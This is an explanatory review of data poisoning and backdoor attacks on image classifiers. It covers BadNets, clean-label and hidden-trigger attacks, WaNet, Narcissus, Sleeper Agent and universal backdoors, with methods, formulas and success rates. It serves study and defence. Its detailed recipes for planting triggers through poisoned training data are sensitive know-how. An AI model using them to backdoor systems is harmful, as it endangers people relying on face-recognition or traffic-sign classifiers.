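# Data poisoning and universal backdoors in image models: attack methods and the limits of detection

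## What data poisoning and backdoors are

Data poisoning is an attack in which someone alters part of a machine-learning model's training data so that the trained model misbehaves. One form of misbehaviour is a backdoor, a learned behaviour that stays dormant until a secret pattern, called the trigger, appears in the input. In an image classifier, which sorts pictures into a fixed list of classes, the attacker usually wants the model to put every image containing the trigger into one chosen class, the target class, whatever else the image shows. A traffic-sign classifier with a backdoor might read ordinary signs correctly but mistake a stop sign with a yellow square stuck on it for a speed limit sign. Many researchers call backdoors "trojans".

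### How a classifier picks up a pattern

The network receives an image as a list of pixel values. Each layer multiplies its inputs by weights, adds constants, applies a fixed non-linear function and passes the result on. The final step turns the last layer's output into a probability for each class, and the network predicts the class with the highest probability.

Training adjusts the network's weights to fit a training set of images xᵢ with labels zᵢ. A loss function L measures how far the network's output F(xᵢ) is from the label zᵢ, and the training algorithm looks for weights that minimize the total loss, Σ L(F(xᵢ), zᵢ).

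If a feature of the images reliably goes with a label, weights that respond to it lower the loss, whether the feature is meaningful, like the outline of an octagon, or arbitrary, like a coloured square in a corner. This happens even without an attacker. In *Trojans in Artificial Intelligence*, the final report of a US intelligence research programme on backdoors, Reese, Kulp-McDowall and colleagues (2026) give the example of models that always associate cows with grassy backgrounds. They found that an attacker could exploit such shortcuts like a planted trigger, and they call them natural Trojans (natural backdoors, in the vocabulary used here).

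Someone who poisons a dataset creates this sort of shortcut on purpose. In the simplest version, the attacker adds the trigger to some images from outside the target class and gives them all the target label. On those images the trigger is the best available predictor of the label, since everything else in the picture points to a different class. The other images keep their proper labels, so the weights with the lowest total loss use the ordinary features when the trigger is absent and the trigger when it is present. A backdoored model can therefore remain nearly as accurate as a clean one on images without the trigger.

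Much of the research on attack and defence looks at an image's representation, the vector of features that the network computes for it, usually in the last layer before the class scores. An attacker who can change only the training data cannot compute the victim's representations, because the victim's model may not exist yet. Attackers usually use a public model in its place, called a surrogate model. In *Diversity Matters* (2026), for instance, the attacker runs the training images through a public pretrained network only to decide which of them to poison.

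### Measuring an attack

Abbasi, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Backdoor Attacks and Defenses in Computer Vision Domain*, set out the usual measures. Clean accuracy is the probability that the model f gives an ordinary test image x its correct label y:

CA = Pr[f(x) = y]

The attack success rate is the probability that a test image lands in the target class t after the attacker has added the trigger, an operation written T:

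ASR = Pr[f(T(x)) = t]

When measuring a backdoor's success rate, careful researchers leave out test images that already belong to the target class. Otherwise, with ten equally common classes, a perfect classifier with no backdoor would show a success rate of 10 per cent. A universal backdoor can send any image into any class by using a different trigger for each class, so researchers average its success rate over the target classes.

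Two numbers also describe the size of the attack. The poison count B is the number of training samples the attacker altered, and the poison rate r = B/N is that count as a share of all N samples in the training set. The count is the better guide to how much work the attacker had to do, because the same rate can mean very different counts. A poison rate of 0.1 per cent means 50 images in a training set of 50,000 and a million images in a set of a billion.

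### BadNets

Gu, Dolan-Gavitt and Garg (2017) showed how this works on street signs in *BadNets*. They were concerned about outsourced training. Training a large network was expensive, so many users sent their data and a description of the network to a cloud service, which sent back trained weights. In the paper's scenario, the attacker is that service. It can do anything during training, as long as the weights fit the architecture the user requested and are accurate enough for the user to accept.

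An attacker cannot change the network's architecture without the user noticing. Otherwise, a backdoor would be easy to build from two networks, one that classifies the image and one that detects the trigger, with a final layer that overrides the classification when the trigger is detected. Gu and colleagues therefore asked whether a single ordinary network could do both jobs, and they used poisoned training data to find the weights.

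They worked with 8,612 images of US traffic signs in three classes: stop signs, speed limits and warnings. They tried three triggers (a yellow square, a picture of a bomb and a picture of a flower), each about the size of a Post-it note and placed near the bottom of the sign. For each image they wanted to poison they made a version with the trigger pasted on, scaled to the size of the sign, and they labelled the marked stop signs as speed limits. The results, in per cent:

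| | Honest network | Yellow square | Bomb | Flower |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean accuracy, average | 90.0 | 89.3 | 87.1 | 90.2 |
| Clean accuracy, speed-limit signs only | 88.3 | 82.9 | 76.3 | 84.7 |
| Triggered stop signs read as speed limits | – | 90.3 | 94.2 | 93.7 |

Gu and colleagues also stuck a real yellow Post-it on a stop sign near their office and photographed it. The network classified the sign as a speed-limit sign with 95 per cent confidence. One photograph is not enough to measure a success rate, but it shows that a trigger added digitally during training can work as a piece of paper in front of a camera.

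In a sign classifier trained to assign marked signs to random wrong classes, three groups of neurons in the last convolutional layer became active only when the trigger was present, so the single network had in effect learned its own trigger detector.

Gu and colleagues also tested whether a backdoor still works after a user adapts the network to a new task. They kept the early layers of a backdoored network trained on US traffic signs and retrained the final layers on clean images of Swedish signs. The new network scored 74.9 per cent on ordinary Swedish signs and 61.6 per cent on signs with the trigger, compared with 72.7 and 70.2 per cent for a network adapted from a clean one. The larger drop in the paper's abstract, 25 per cent, comes from a version in which they also multiplied the input weights of the trigger neurons by 20, which poisoned data alone does not do.

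### Why ordinary test images do not reveal a backdoor

The user in this scenario tests the network on a validation set, a collection of labelled images kept out of training, and accepts it only if its accuracy reaches some threshold.

If an honest network and a backdoored one give the same answer on every image without the trigger, they have the same accuracy on any validation set without triggers, however large. If the trigger appears by chance in a share q of ordinary images, the two accuracies can differ by at most q. The attacker chooses the trigger and can therefore keep q close to zero. In a companion experiment on handwritten digits, Gu and colleagues used bright pixels in the bottom right corner as the trigger, after checking that this corner was always dark in the original images. One of their backdoored networks had an error rate of 0.48 per cent on clean digits, against 0.50 per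 cent for the honest network, and misread more than 99 per cent of triggered digits in the way they had chosen.

Real backdoored networks do not perform exactly like honestly trained ones on clean images, as the street-sign table shows. With the bomb as the trigger, accuracy on clean speed-limit signs fell by 12 points, though the average over all signs mostly hides the drop. A user with an honestly trained network for comparison might have become suspicious. But users who outsource training generally have no such network, and a low score on one class can have many harmless causes. The low score also would not reveal that the trigger was a bomb.

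### Attacks that resemble backdoors

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), the 2025 edition of the US National Institute of Standards and Technology's NIST AI 100-2, is the current official taxonomy. It classifies attacks by the type of AI system, the stage of its life cycle, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It divides poisoning into availability poisoning, which degrades a model's overall performance; targeted poisoning, which changes its output on a few chosen inputs; backdoor poisoning; and model poisoning, in which the attacker controls the model's parameters.

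An adversarial example is an input modified, often imperceptibly, so that an honestly trained model misclassifies it. This is not poisoning, because the attacker exploits errors the model already makes and needs no access to training. For example, other researchers had already designed stickers that made an honestly trained network misread stop signs, but the design of such a sticker depends on the network's weaknesses. A backdoor attacker is free to choose the pattern, even a plain Post-it note, but must first gain access to the training process and later place the trigger in the finished model's input. According to Vassilev and colleagues, backdoor attacks are the only ones in the literature that require control over both training and test data.

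Gu and colleagues doubted that a fix for adversarial examples would also fix backdoors. Neural networks are meant to recognise properties of an input and respond to them in specific ways, and a backdoor is one case of this.

Availability poisoning is much easier to notice because the damage usually shows up in ordinary accuracy figures. In its simplest form, label flipping, the attacker mislabels training examples until the model becomes generally unreliable, which may take a large share of the data. A backdoor attacker instead tries to preserve accuracy on clean inputs, since a model that performs poorly on them may never be used.

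Targeted poisoning is closer to a backdoor, and ordinary accuracy figures do little to reveal it. The attacker chooses an input in advance, such as a particular photograph, and alters the training data so that the model misclassifies it. The photograph itself does not need to be changed. However, the attack affects only inputs chosen before training, whereas a backdoor's owner can add the trigger to any image at any time.

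Tampering with a finished model can produce the same behaviour as poisoning its training data. Abbasi and colleagues describe attackers who edit the weights of a published model, and others who flip individual bits in the memory of the machine that runs it. The training data may be clean in these cases, so inspecting it will not reveal the attack. Defenders then have to check the weights or where they came from.

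### What the attacker and the defender can do

A claim that an attack works means little without its threat model, the set of assumptions about the attacker and the defender. For backdoors, the threat model specifies what the attacker can change, what the attacker knows, and what the defender sees.

The BadNets attacker can change everything about training, while some attackers can change only the data. In *Density-aware Sample-specific Attack* (2026), the attacker replaces a fraction of a public training set but has no influence over the victim's architecture, training procedure or finished model. *Checkerboard* (2026) is a clean-label attack, which further restricts the attacker to images that already belong to the target class and keep their correct labels. Many more people could carry out these data-only attacks than one that needs a corrupt cloud provider.

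Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks by what the attacker knows. In a white-box attack, the attacker knows the training data, the architecture and the training settings. In a black-box attack, the attacker knows little or nothing about the system, and gray-box attacks fall in between. Papers on poisoning do not always use the terms this way. *Diversity Matters* classes its attack as black-box because the attacker knows nothing about the victim's model or how the victim trains it, but the attacker has the entire clean training set, which looks more like a gray-box attack by the NIST definitions. The *Checkerboard* attacker designs the trigger before seeing any training images, knowing only that the task is to classify natural images, so the success rates of the two attacks are hard to compare.

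What defenders can see and control varies just as much. The BadNets user has a finished network and some clean images of her own. Reese and colleagues concentrated on defenders in roughly this position, because many organisations get their models from vendors or public repositories and can see little or none of the original training data. The defender in *SCR* (2026), a method for finding poisoned samples, is far better placed, with the full training set, control over training, and a small set of labelled images that she knows are clean. She still does not know whether anyone has poisoned the data, how many samples are bad, what the trigger looks like or which class is the target. At the other extreme, Abbasi and colleagues include defenders who can only send images to a model and see its outputs, so they cannot clean the training set or repair the weights.

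## The main kinds of attack, by label and by trigger

Attacks with a single target class differ mainly in the labels of the poisoned images and in the trigger. Wrong labels can reveal the attack to anyone who looks at the data, but correct labels make the backdoor harder to plant. The trigger determines how the poisoned images look, what the attacker has to compute beforehand, and whether the attack could work in front of a camera.

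### Dirty-label attacks

In a dirty-label attack, the attacker adds the trigger to images from other classes and gives them the target label, as in BadNets. The BadNets attacker ran the training, so had no need to limit the number of poisoned images. Turner, Tsipras and Mądry (2019), in *Label-Consistent Backdoor Attacks*, repeated the attack on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 50,000 small training images in ten classes such as birds, dogs and trucks. Their trigger was a 3-by-3-pixel black-and-white pattern in one corner. About 75 poisoned images, 0.15 per cent of the training set, were enough for a high success rate. The attacker must be able to put images and labels into the training set but doesn't need to know anything about the model.

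The weakness is that the training set contains trucks labelled "bird". Turner and colleagues trained a classifier on 1,024 clean images. They then used it to rank the images in a training set, 100 of them poisoned, from highest loss to lowest, so that the images whose labels fitted worst came first. The top 300 included about 20 of the poisoned images, whereas a random 300 would have included fewer than one on average. A person looking through the top 300 would have noticed something wrong. Deleting the 20 would not have been enough, though, because 80 poisoned images would have remained and 75 can plant a backdoor.

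### Why correct labels make the attack harder

The most obvious clean-label attack adds the trigger only to images from the target class, which keep their correct labels. Turner and colleagues found that this barely works. Even with the trigger on 1,250 images, a quarter of the target class, the success rate passed 50 per cent for only one of the ten classes. *Narcissus* (Zeng, Pan and colleagues, 2022) compared wrong and correct labels on CIFAR-10, with 25 poisoned images each time. A patch trigger succeeded 88.1 per cent of the time with wrong labels and 2.6 per cent with correct ones.

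A model can learn to label a picture of a bird "bird" from the bird itself, so training gives it little reliance on the trigger. The usual training loss for an image is −log p, where p is the probability the model gives to the image's label. The derivative of this loss with respect to the score of that class is p − 1, and its size measures how strongly the image affects the score during training. If the model already gives a bird picture p = 0.98, the size is only 0.02. A truck labelled "bird" might have p = 0.01, which makes the size 0.99, about fifty times as large, and the trigger is the only thing in the picture that goes with the label.

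An attacker can compensate for the weak effect by poisoning more images, but this lowers the model's accuracy on ordinary images of the target class. When Zeng and colleagues put simple triggers on 70 per cent of the target class, the attack's success rate rose above 90 per cent, but accuracy on ordinary images of that class fell from 94 to about 85 per cent, while every other class stayed above 89. A defender who checks accuracy class by class could notice the gap. When Turner and colleagues poisoned the entire class, the model misclassified every ordinary image of that class because it had come to depend entirely on the trigger.

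### Making the object harder to recognise

Turner and colleagues got around the problem by making the target-class images harder to classify before adding the trigger. In one version, they used a generative adversarial network, a model that turns points in a latent space into images. They found the point that best reproduced a target-class image and the point that best reproduced an image from another class, then generated a new image from the point a fifth of the way from the first to the second.

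In the other version they made an adversarial perturbation, a small change that raises the loss of an existing classifier as much as possible:

x_adv = argmax L(x′, y), subject to ‖x′ − x‖ ≤ ε

Here y is the correct label and ε limits the size of the change. They chose ε = 300, measured as Euclidean length on pixel values from 0 to 255. A CIFAR-10 image has 3,072 values, so a change of this length amounts to about 5 units per value. All the images they inspected at this setting still matched their labels. With 75 images altered this way, the attack succeeded more than half the time for half of the target classes.

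The perturbations worked better than the generated images. Turner and colleagues suggest that the generated images were blurry and had few clear features, so the model could classify them in training with only a weak link between trigger and label. At test time, however, the trigger must override the clear features of another class. Perturbed images contain features of a wrong class, so the model has to learn in training to let the trigger override them. An experiment with random noise fits this explanation, since a little noise on the poisoned images helped the attack and a lot weakened it. When Turner and colleagues measured the loss on poisoned images with the trigger removed, it stayed high throughout training, which means the model was classifying the poisoned images mostly by the trigger.

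Both methods need pictures from outside the target class, which an attacker may not have. Someone who contributes photographs of her own face to a face-recognition dataset can alter them, but she may not know who else is in the dataset.

### Choosing a trigger that fits the class

Narcissus, the attack of Zeng and colleagues, leaves the object alone and improves the trigger. A corner pattern has nothing to do with birds, so the model has to learn the connection from scratch. Zeng and colleagues instead compute a pattern δ that makes a surrogate model f_s more confident about images that already belong to the target class t:

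δ* = argmin Σ L(f_s(x + δ), t)

The sum runs over target-class images x, and δ may change each pixel value by at most 16 on the 0–255 scale. The resulting faint pattern strongly pushes a classifier toward the target class, so a few poisoned images are enough to make it a trigger. To build the surrogate, the attacker needs target-class images and some public images for a similar task. The public images need not include any of the victim's classes.

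Zeng and colleagues tested the attack on CIFAR-10, on PubFig, which has photographs of 83 public figures, and on Tiny-ImageNet, which has 100,000 images in 200 classes. The success rates, in per cent:

| | CIFAR-10, 25 poisoned images | PubFig, 3 images | Tiny-ImageNet, 50 images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels | 88.1 | 0.0 | 0.4 |
| Patch, correct labels | 2.6 | 0.0 | 0.2 |
| Label-consistent attack | 3.2 | 0.2 | 1.7 |
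| Narcissus | 97.4 | 99.9 | 85.8 |

On Tiny-ImageNet the patch failed even with wrong labels. With this number of poisoned images, the choice of trigger mattered more than the labels. Accuracy on clean images of the target class hardly changed. The attack also worked when the surrogate and victim models had different architectures, with success rates on CIFAR-10 between 82 and 100 per cent. Someone inspecting the training data would see correctly labelled birds with slight noise. At test time, however, Zeng and colleagues tripled the strength of the pattern, arguing that people check incoming images less carefully than training data. The success rates in the table are for this stronger version.

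### Attacks that change only labels

Some attackers, such as people paid to label the data, can change labels but not images. Their simplest approach is to use something that already appears in a few photographs as the trigger. For example, an attacker could label every picture of someone in a red hat as one particular person. This works for the same reason as an ordinary dirty-label attack.

The attacker needs a feature, such as a red hat, that appears in enough images to poison the model but few enough that the attacker can relabel most of them. If most people in red hats keep their correct labels, the hat is only a weak predictor of the attacker's label. A person checking the data would find wrong labels on unedited images and might well assume they were careless mistakes.

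### Patches

A patch trigger replaces the pixels in a small area of an image. It is easy to apply but usually visible. Data augmentation, the common practice of training on randomly cropped and mirrored copies of each image, can also weaken the trigger by cutting off or moving a pattern placed in a corner. Turner and colleagues found that augmentation made their one-corner pattern almost useless, but when they put the pattern in all four corners, the attack worked better with augmentation than without it. They suspect that augmentation makes the images harder to learn, so the model relies more on the trigger.

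They also made a fainter patch by adding 16 to some pixel values and subtracting 16 from others, instead of using pure black and white. With this patch, 75 images were too few, but 300 still worked. The attacker can train with the faint patch and use the full-strength one later. Wherever the faint patch had a success rate above 20 per cent, the full-strength patch raised it to close to 100 per cent.

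### Blended images

A blended trigger is a whole image t mixed faintly into the original image x:

x′ = (1 − a)x + a t

The number a, between 0 and 1, is the share of the trigger in the mixture. Suppose a pixel has a brightness of 100 and a = 0.1. If the trigger's brightness at that point is 200, the new value is 0.9 × 100 + 0.1 × 200 = 110, and if the trigger's brightness is 20, the new value is 92. With a = 0.2, the values would be 120 and 84, and the trigger would be easier to see.

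In *Targeted Backdoor Attacks on Deep Learning Systems Using Data Poisoning*, Chen, Liu and colleagues (2017) blended a Hello Kitty cartoon or a random pattern into photographs of faces. They assumed an attacker who knows neither the model nor the training data, such as an employee who slips a few images into a company's face-recognition dataset. They kept the blended image faint in the training photographs to avoid notice, and could make it stronger at test time. With 115 poisoned images among about 600,000, the attack succeeded more than 80 per cent of the time.

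The 115 poisoned images make up only about 0.02 per cent of the dataset, but they all carry one person's name, which makes the attack easier to spot. The dataset covers 1,283 people, with an average of about 470 images each, so the poisoned images would make up about a fifth of an average target's pictures. Anyone who looked through those pictures would see many that show other people.

*The Eminence in Shadow* (Feng, Pu and colleagues, 2026) describes an attack that computes the blended pattern so that images from all classes have nearly the same representation in a surrogate model. The attack reduces the average distance ‖F(x′ᵢ) − F(x′ⱼ)‖ between the representations F of pairs of triggered images. Because the images come from every class, their common representation should end up in a region between the classes that contains few ordinary training images. A handful of poisoned images can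 therefore determine how the model labels the whole region.

Feng and colleagues report success rates above 99 per cent on CIFAR-10 at a poison rate of 0.01 per cent, or five images, whether the poisoned images had wrong or correct labels. If other groups can reproduce this, correct labels are no longer much of an obstacle once the attacker has optimised the trigger. But the paper claims that clean accuracy fell by less than half a percentage point, while its convolutional networks lost 2.2 to 7.6 points on Tiny-ImageNet. Ten altered images among 100,000 should not do that much damage, and Zeng and colleagues lost only 0.2 points with 50 images on the same dataset. Perhaps the clean and poisoned networks differed in some other way. The paper also gives 7 per cent as the lowest poison rate at which a BadNets patch reaches 90 per cent success. Other researchers have needed far less, so the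 comparison exaggerates the improvement.

### Warped images

In *WaNet*, Nguyen and Tran (2021) bend the image slightly rather than adding anything to it. They choose random shifts at the points of a coarse grid, 4 by 4 in their experiments, and interpolate between them to get a smooth displacement for every pixel. The same displacement field serves as the trigger for all images. People are poor at noticing small distortions in a picture, though they easily notice foreign objects.

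In Nguyen and Tran's attack, the attacker controls the whole training process and delivers a finished model. During training, the attacker applies the secret warp to about 10 per cent of the images and gives them the target label. Another 20 per cent get a different, randomly disturbed warp and keep their correct labels. Without this second group, the network learned to react to pixel-level traces of the warping operation instead of the particular warp. On CIFAR-10, the finished model had a clean accuracy of 94.2 per cent and an attack success rate of 99.6 per cent. When Nguyen and Tran used a phone camera to photograph 50 warped images on a screen, 96 per cent still triggered the backdoor.

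In a test of how visible the triggers are, 40 people learned how each attack works and then judged whether traffic-sign images were genuine. For each type of trigger, half the images had been altered. The participants took 38.6 per cent of the warped images for genuine, compared with 8.7 per cent for patches and 1.4 per cent for blended images. Guessing would give 50 per cent, so even the warped images were still somewhat detectable. People could recognise some of them because round signs had become slightly oval.

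The participants did not see any labels. Feng and colleagues list WaNet as a clean-label attack, but Nguyen and Tran change the labels of the images with the secret warp. Anyone with access to the training set would find thousands of mislabelled images. The mislabelled images go unnoticed only because the victim receives the model without the data.

### Patterns that differ from image to image

A trigger can vary from image to image. Abbasi and colleagues describe the Input-Aware Dynamic attack of 2020, in which the attacker trains a second network, called a generator, to produce a separate trigger for each image. A trigger made for one image does not work on another. A defender therefore could not find a common mark by comparing poisoned images, or use one recovered trigger to recognise the others.

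Here the attacker keeps the generator secret and has to run it on every image at test time, so a ready-made sticker would not work. WaNet is an intermediate case, because it applies the same warp to every image but the effect on the pixels depends on the picture. The warp changes many pixels around the edge of a sign but almost nothing in a patch of blank sky.

### Physical objects

To fool a face-recognition camera at a door, an attacker needs a trigger she can wear. Chen and colleagues used images of reading glasses and purple sunglasses. When they digitally added the sunglasses to 57 training faces, the model identified over 90 per cent of test faces wearing them as the target. The success rate also exceeded 90 per cent when the glasses were only a faint overlay (a = 0.2) in the 57 training images and at full strength in the test images, so the training data need not show the object clearly.

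Physical triggers are less dependable than digital ones. According to Abbasi and colleagues, studies with sunglasses, stickers, T-shirts and Post-it notes found high success rates in many conditions, but the results depended on placement, viewing angle and image quality. Zeng and colleagues tried to allow for such variation in a physical version of Narcissus. They confined the trigger to a small square and optimised it over random positions, rotations and changes of hue.

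### Hidden triggers

In a hidden-trigger attack, the attacker makes small changes to correctly labelled training images, but no training image contains the trigger, which first appears in an input to the finished model. An image affects a model only through its gradient, the direction in which it pushes the weights during training. Images that look quite different can push the weights in similar directions, so the altered images can train the model to link the trigger to a label without containing it.

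In an earlier method, the Hidden Trigger Backdoor Attack, the attacker alters target-class images until a known network gives them almost the same representations as triggered images from another class. If the victim reuses that network and retrains only its last layer, the new classifier tends to put both kinds of image in the target class. The resemblance is lost if the victim trains a network from scratch, because the new network represents the images differently. In *Sleeper Agent*, Souri, Fowl and colleagues measured success rates of only 3.5 to 5 per cent in that case.

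Their own attack, Sleeper Agent, matches gradients. Suppose the attacker wants a model to classify dogs correctly but to mistake them for cats when they carry a small coloured patch p. The attacker's loss is the average loss on patched dog images with the label "cat":

L_adv = average of L(F(x + p; θ), cat)

Here θ stands for the model's weights. Training on patched dogs labelled "cat" would lower this loss, but those images would be easy to spot. Souri and colleagues take real cat images, keep the label "cat", and add small perturbations δᵢ so that the gradient of the training loss on the cats, L_train, points in the same direction as the gradient of L_adv. They measure the mismatch as

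A = 1 − (∇L_train · ∇L_adv) / (‖∇L_train‖ ‖∇L_adv‖)

which is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the gradients. When A is close to 0, a training step that improves the model on the altered cats also teaches it to mistake patched dogs for cats.

The gradients depend on θ, which changes throughout training, and the attacker can compute them only on a surrogate. Souri and colleagues therefore retrain the surrogate on the poisoned data several times and readjust the perturbations after each round. They also choose the target-class images with the largest gradients, since these influence training most. On CIFAR-10, with 500 altered images, gradient matching succeeded 34 per cent of the time without these additions and 85 per cent with both. With 50 altered images and both additions, it succeeded 25 per cent of the time.

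They then tried the attack on ImageNet, a much larger dataset with 1,000 classes and about 1.28 million training images. They altered 0.05 per cent of the training images, changing each pixel value by at most 16 out of 255, and retrained the surrogate twice. The victim had the same architecture as the surrogate but started from different random weights. The attack succeeded on 44 per cent of patched source-class images with the ResNet-18 architecture and 41 per cent with MobileNetV2. Without retraining the surrogate, the success rate on ResNet-18 was 22 per cent. Clean accuracy fell by about two points on ResNet-18 and three on MobileNetV2.

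These rates cover one source class and one target class at a time, so they are not comparable with those of attacks that redirect images from every class. A poison rate of 0.05 per cent of ImageNet is about 640 images, but in the paper's standard design they all belong to the target class, so the attack alters roughly half of a typical class. Success depended heavily on the pair of classes and on the surrogate. On CIFAR-10, perturbations made with a single ResNet-18 worked about 30 per cent of the time on other architectures. A mixed group of surrogates that did not include the victim's architecture raised this to 54 per cent.

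### Borderline cases

A model can acquire a natural backdoor from data that nobody has tampered with. If most photographs of one bird species in a dataset come from the same agency and carry its watermark, the model may learn to rely on the watermark. This is not poisoning, but the backdoor could be strong, since the simple clean-label attacks that passed 90 per cent success used a similar pattern, with a mark on 70 per cent of one class and nowhere else. If someone had added the watermarks to plant a backdoor, it would be a clean-label attack, but the images could be identical pixel for pixel, so only their history would distinguish the two cases.

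An attacker can use a common pair of glasses as the trigger and keep only its link to the target secret. But other people may wear the same glasses and set off the backdoor by accident. Chen and colleagues therefore also measured how often a "wrong key", such as a different pair, activates the backdoor, and aimed for a rate of zero.

Chen and colleagues also described an attack whose trigger is a single photograph. The attacker adds five slightly noisy copies of it to the training data under the target's name, and the system then accepts other noisy copies as the target. They call this a backdoor, but it is closer to targeted poisoning because it affects only variations of one image chosen before training.

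Narcissus is similar to an adversarial example attack, because its trigger is designed to look like the target class to a classifier. Such a trigger might also fool an unpoisoned model. Zeng and colleagues list a success rate of 0.4 per cent for a clean CIFAR-10 model, which suggests that the attack needs the poisoning. However, they do not specify in their table which attack's trigger they used.

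Whether a label is correct is a matter of degree. Turner and colleagues found that larger perturbations made their clean-label attack stronger but also made the images look less like the labeled class. At some point such an attack becomes a dirty-label one, and different viewers will put that point in different places.

### Comparison of the attacks

The figures below are for CIFAR-10 unless the table names another dataset. The attackers had different knowledge and capabilities, so the success rates can't be used to rank the attacks.

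| Attack | What the attacker needs | What a person checking the data would see | Altered training images | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Patch, wrong labels | To add images and labels | Mislabelled images with a small pattern | 25 (0.05%) | 88% |
| Patch, correct labels | To alter target-class images | Correct labels, small pattern | 25 (0.05%) | 3% |
| Label-consistent | The same, plus images from other classes | Correct labels, slight distortion, small pattern | 75 (0.15%) | Over 50% for half the target classes |
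| Narcissus | Target-class images and related public images | Correct labels, faint noise | 25 (0.05%) | 97% |
| Blended image (faces) | To add images and labels | Strangers under the target's name, faint overlay | 115 (0.02%) | Over 80% |
| Sunglasses (faces) | To add images and labels | Strangers in sunglasses under the target's name | 57 (0.01%) | Over 90% |
| Eminence | A surrogate model and a small dataset | Faint overlay, with wrong or correct labels | 5 (0.01%) | Over 99% |
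| WaNet | Control of all training | Slightly bent images, many mislabelled | About 30%, a third of them mislabelled | Over 99% |
| Sleeper Agent (ImageNet) | Training data and a surrogate model | Correct labels, faint noise, no trigger | About 640 (0.05%) | 41–44%, from one source class |

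## Universal backdoors and how classes share a trigger

An attacker whose backdoor targets a single class has to choose that class before the victim trains the model. A large classifier can distinguish thousands of classes, and people reuse it for many purposes because training another one is expensive, so the attacker is unlikely to know which class will matter later. A universal backdoor lets the attacker make the model assign any image to any class, and choose the class only when using the finished model.

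*M-to-N Backdoor Paradigm* (Hou, Hua et al., 2022) gives the example of a company that uses face recognition to control the door to each manager's office. A thief who wants documents from several offices has to pass as several managers, but a backdoor with one target class lets the thief pass as only one.

### Definition

In a single-target attack, the trigger operation T depends at most on the image. In a universal backdoor it also depends on the class c that the attacker wants. Doan, Lao and Li (2022), in *Marksman Backdoor*, write the goal as

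f(x) = y and f(T(c, x)) = c, for every image x and every class c

where f is the model and y is the correct label of x. The first condition keeps the model accurate on ordinary images, and the second gives the attacker a working trigger for every class.

No trained model meets this goal exactly. *Universal Backdoor Attacks* (Schneider, Lukas and Kerschbaum, 2023), which introduced the name, therefore reports the success rate averaged over all classes. This average seems to include test images that already belong to the target class, so with 1,000 classes, a rate of 0.1 per cent means the attack had no effect.

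### Attacks with similar names

An all-to-all backdoor sounds universal but gives the attacker much less. It has one trigger, and the true class of the image decides where the image goes. In the usual version, with the K classes numbered from 0 to K − 1, the model moves each triggered image to the next class:

f(T(x)) = (y + 1) mod K

With a backdoor that shifts each class to the next one, an attacker can make a CIFAR-10 model misclassify a photograph of a cat only as "deer", the class after "cat". To get a different wrong label, the attacker needs an image from another class.

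All-to-all backdoors are harder to plant than many-to-one backdoors, because the model has to recognise both the trigger and the true class. In *Enhancing All-to-X Backdoor Attacks with Optimized Target Class Mapping*, Wang, Tian and colleagues (2025) poisoned 0.2 per cent of CIFAR-10 with a small white square. The attack succeeded 87.8 per cent of the time with one target class and 43.8 per cent with all ten. They got better results by pairing groups of similar classes with a target that looked very different, but the attacker still had to choose the pairs before training.

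*Universal adversarial perturbations* (2016) describes a single faint pattern that makes a network trained without poisoning misclassify most natural images, and the same pattern often works on other networks. "Universal" here refers to images and networks, not target classes, and the attacker does not choose the new label. An attacker who wants a chosen class can compute an ordinary adversarial example, but must do so separately for each image, whereas the owner of a universal backdoor can stamp a ready-made pattern on any picture.

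### Marksman and other early versions

Doan and colleagues created a universal backdoor with an attack called Marksman, but their attacker has far more power than one who can only poison data. The attacker controls training, has full access to the model and delivers the finished model to the victim.

During training, the attacker builds two networks together. One is the classifier f. The other is a generator g, which takes an image and a target class and produces a faint pattern to add to the image:

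T(c, x) = x + g(c, x)

The classifier learns to minimize

Σ L(f(x), y) + α Σ L(f(T(c, x)), c)

The first sum keeps the classifier accurate on ordinary images, the second plants the backdoor, and α sets the balance between them. The generator learns patterns that make the second sum small, within a tight limit on how much any pixel may change. Doan and colleagues updated the generator only once in each pass through the data, because constant changes to the triggers slowed the classifier's training.

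With 10 per cent of the samples poisoned, Marksman succeeded at least 99.7 per cent of the time on four small datasets, the largest being Tiny-ImageNet, with 200 classes. Clean accuracy fell by at most one percentage point. Doan and colleagues also tested a simpler attack that gave each class its own patch and trained on all the patches at once. At the same poison rate, it succeeded 48.7 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and 0.3 per cent on Tiny-ImageNet. At a poison rate of 50 per cent, it worked on both, but clean accuracy fell by more than five percentage points.

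Marksman may not need control of training as much as its threat model suggests. Doan and colleagues froze a generator they had already trained, used it to poison a dataset, and trained a new classifier on that dataset in the ordinary way. The attack succeeded more than 99 per cent of the time on CIFAR-10 and on a set of German traffic signs, even when the new classifier had a different architecture. These results are hard to reconcile with Hou and colleagues' claim that Marksman has limited transfer between architectures. However, the attacker still needs enough data and computing power to train the first classifier, and both datasets in the test are small.

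Doan and colleagues claimed to be the first to study backdoors of this kind, and Schneider and colleagues made the same claim a year later. Salem, Wen and colleagues had already come close in *Dynamic Backdoor Attacks Against Machine Learning Models* (2020), where they planted backdoors for every class in three datasets of eight to ten classes each. In the simplest version, they divided the image into areas, one per class, and a random pattern anywhere in a class's area made the model assign the image to that class. This worked almost every time, and accuracy on clean CIFAR-10 images fell only from 92.4 to 92 per cent. Salem and colleagues mostly assumed that the attacker controlled training, but they pointed out that poisoning the data would be enough for this version.

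Giving each class its own area becomes impractical when there are many classes. A 224 by 224 pixel image, a common size for ImageNet models, has room for 784 separate 8 by 8 pixel squares, fewer than ImageNet's 1,000 classes. Salem and colleagues also built a generator that produces a different pattern for each class, so classes can share the same area, but they tested it on the same small datasets.

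Hou and colleagues' attack requires only poisoned data, typically 2 per cent of the training set. They give each target class several triggers, any of which works alone. Because they plant the triggers only in images from non-target classes, the attack as designed cannot target every class.

Earlier work had already given every class a trigger. Schneider and colleagues showed that this was possible on a dataset with 1,000 classes, without control of training and with only two altered images per class.

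### The cost of treating each class separately

The obvious way to build a universal backdoor is to run a single-target attack once for each class. Lin, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *IU*, estimate the cost for ImageNet-1K, the 1,000-class dataset on which Souri and colleagues tested Sleeper Agent. If each class needs 120 poisoned images, the attacker has to alter

1,000 × 120 = 120,000 images

or about 9.4 per cent of the dataset. (Lin and colleagues put the share at over 10 per cent, as do Schneider and colleagues, who assume hundreds of images per class.) Few attackers could alter that many images, and a victim would have many chances to notice.

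The estimate assumes that learning one trigger doesn't help the model learn another, which is reasonable when the triggers are unrelated. But if the attacker could design triggers that shared parts with consistent meanings, each poisoned image would help teach the model many triggers at once.

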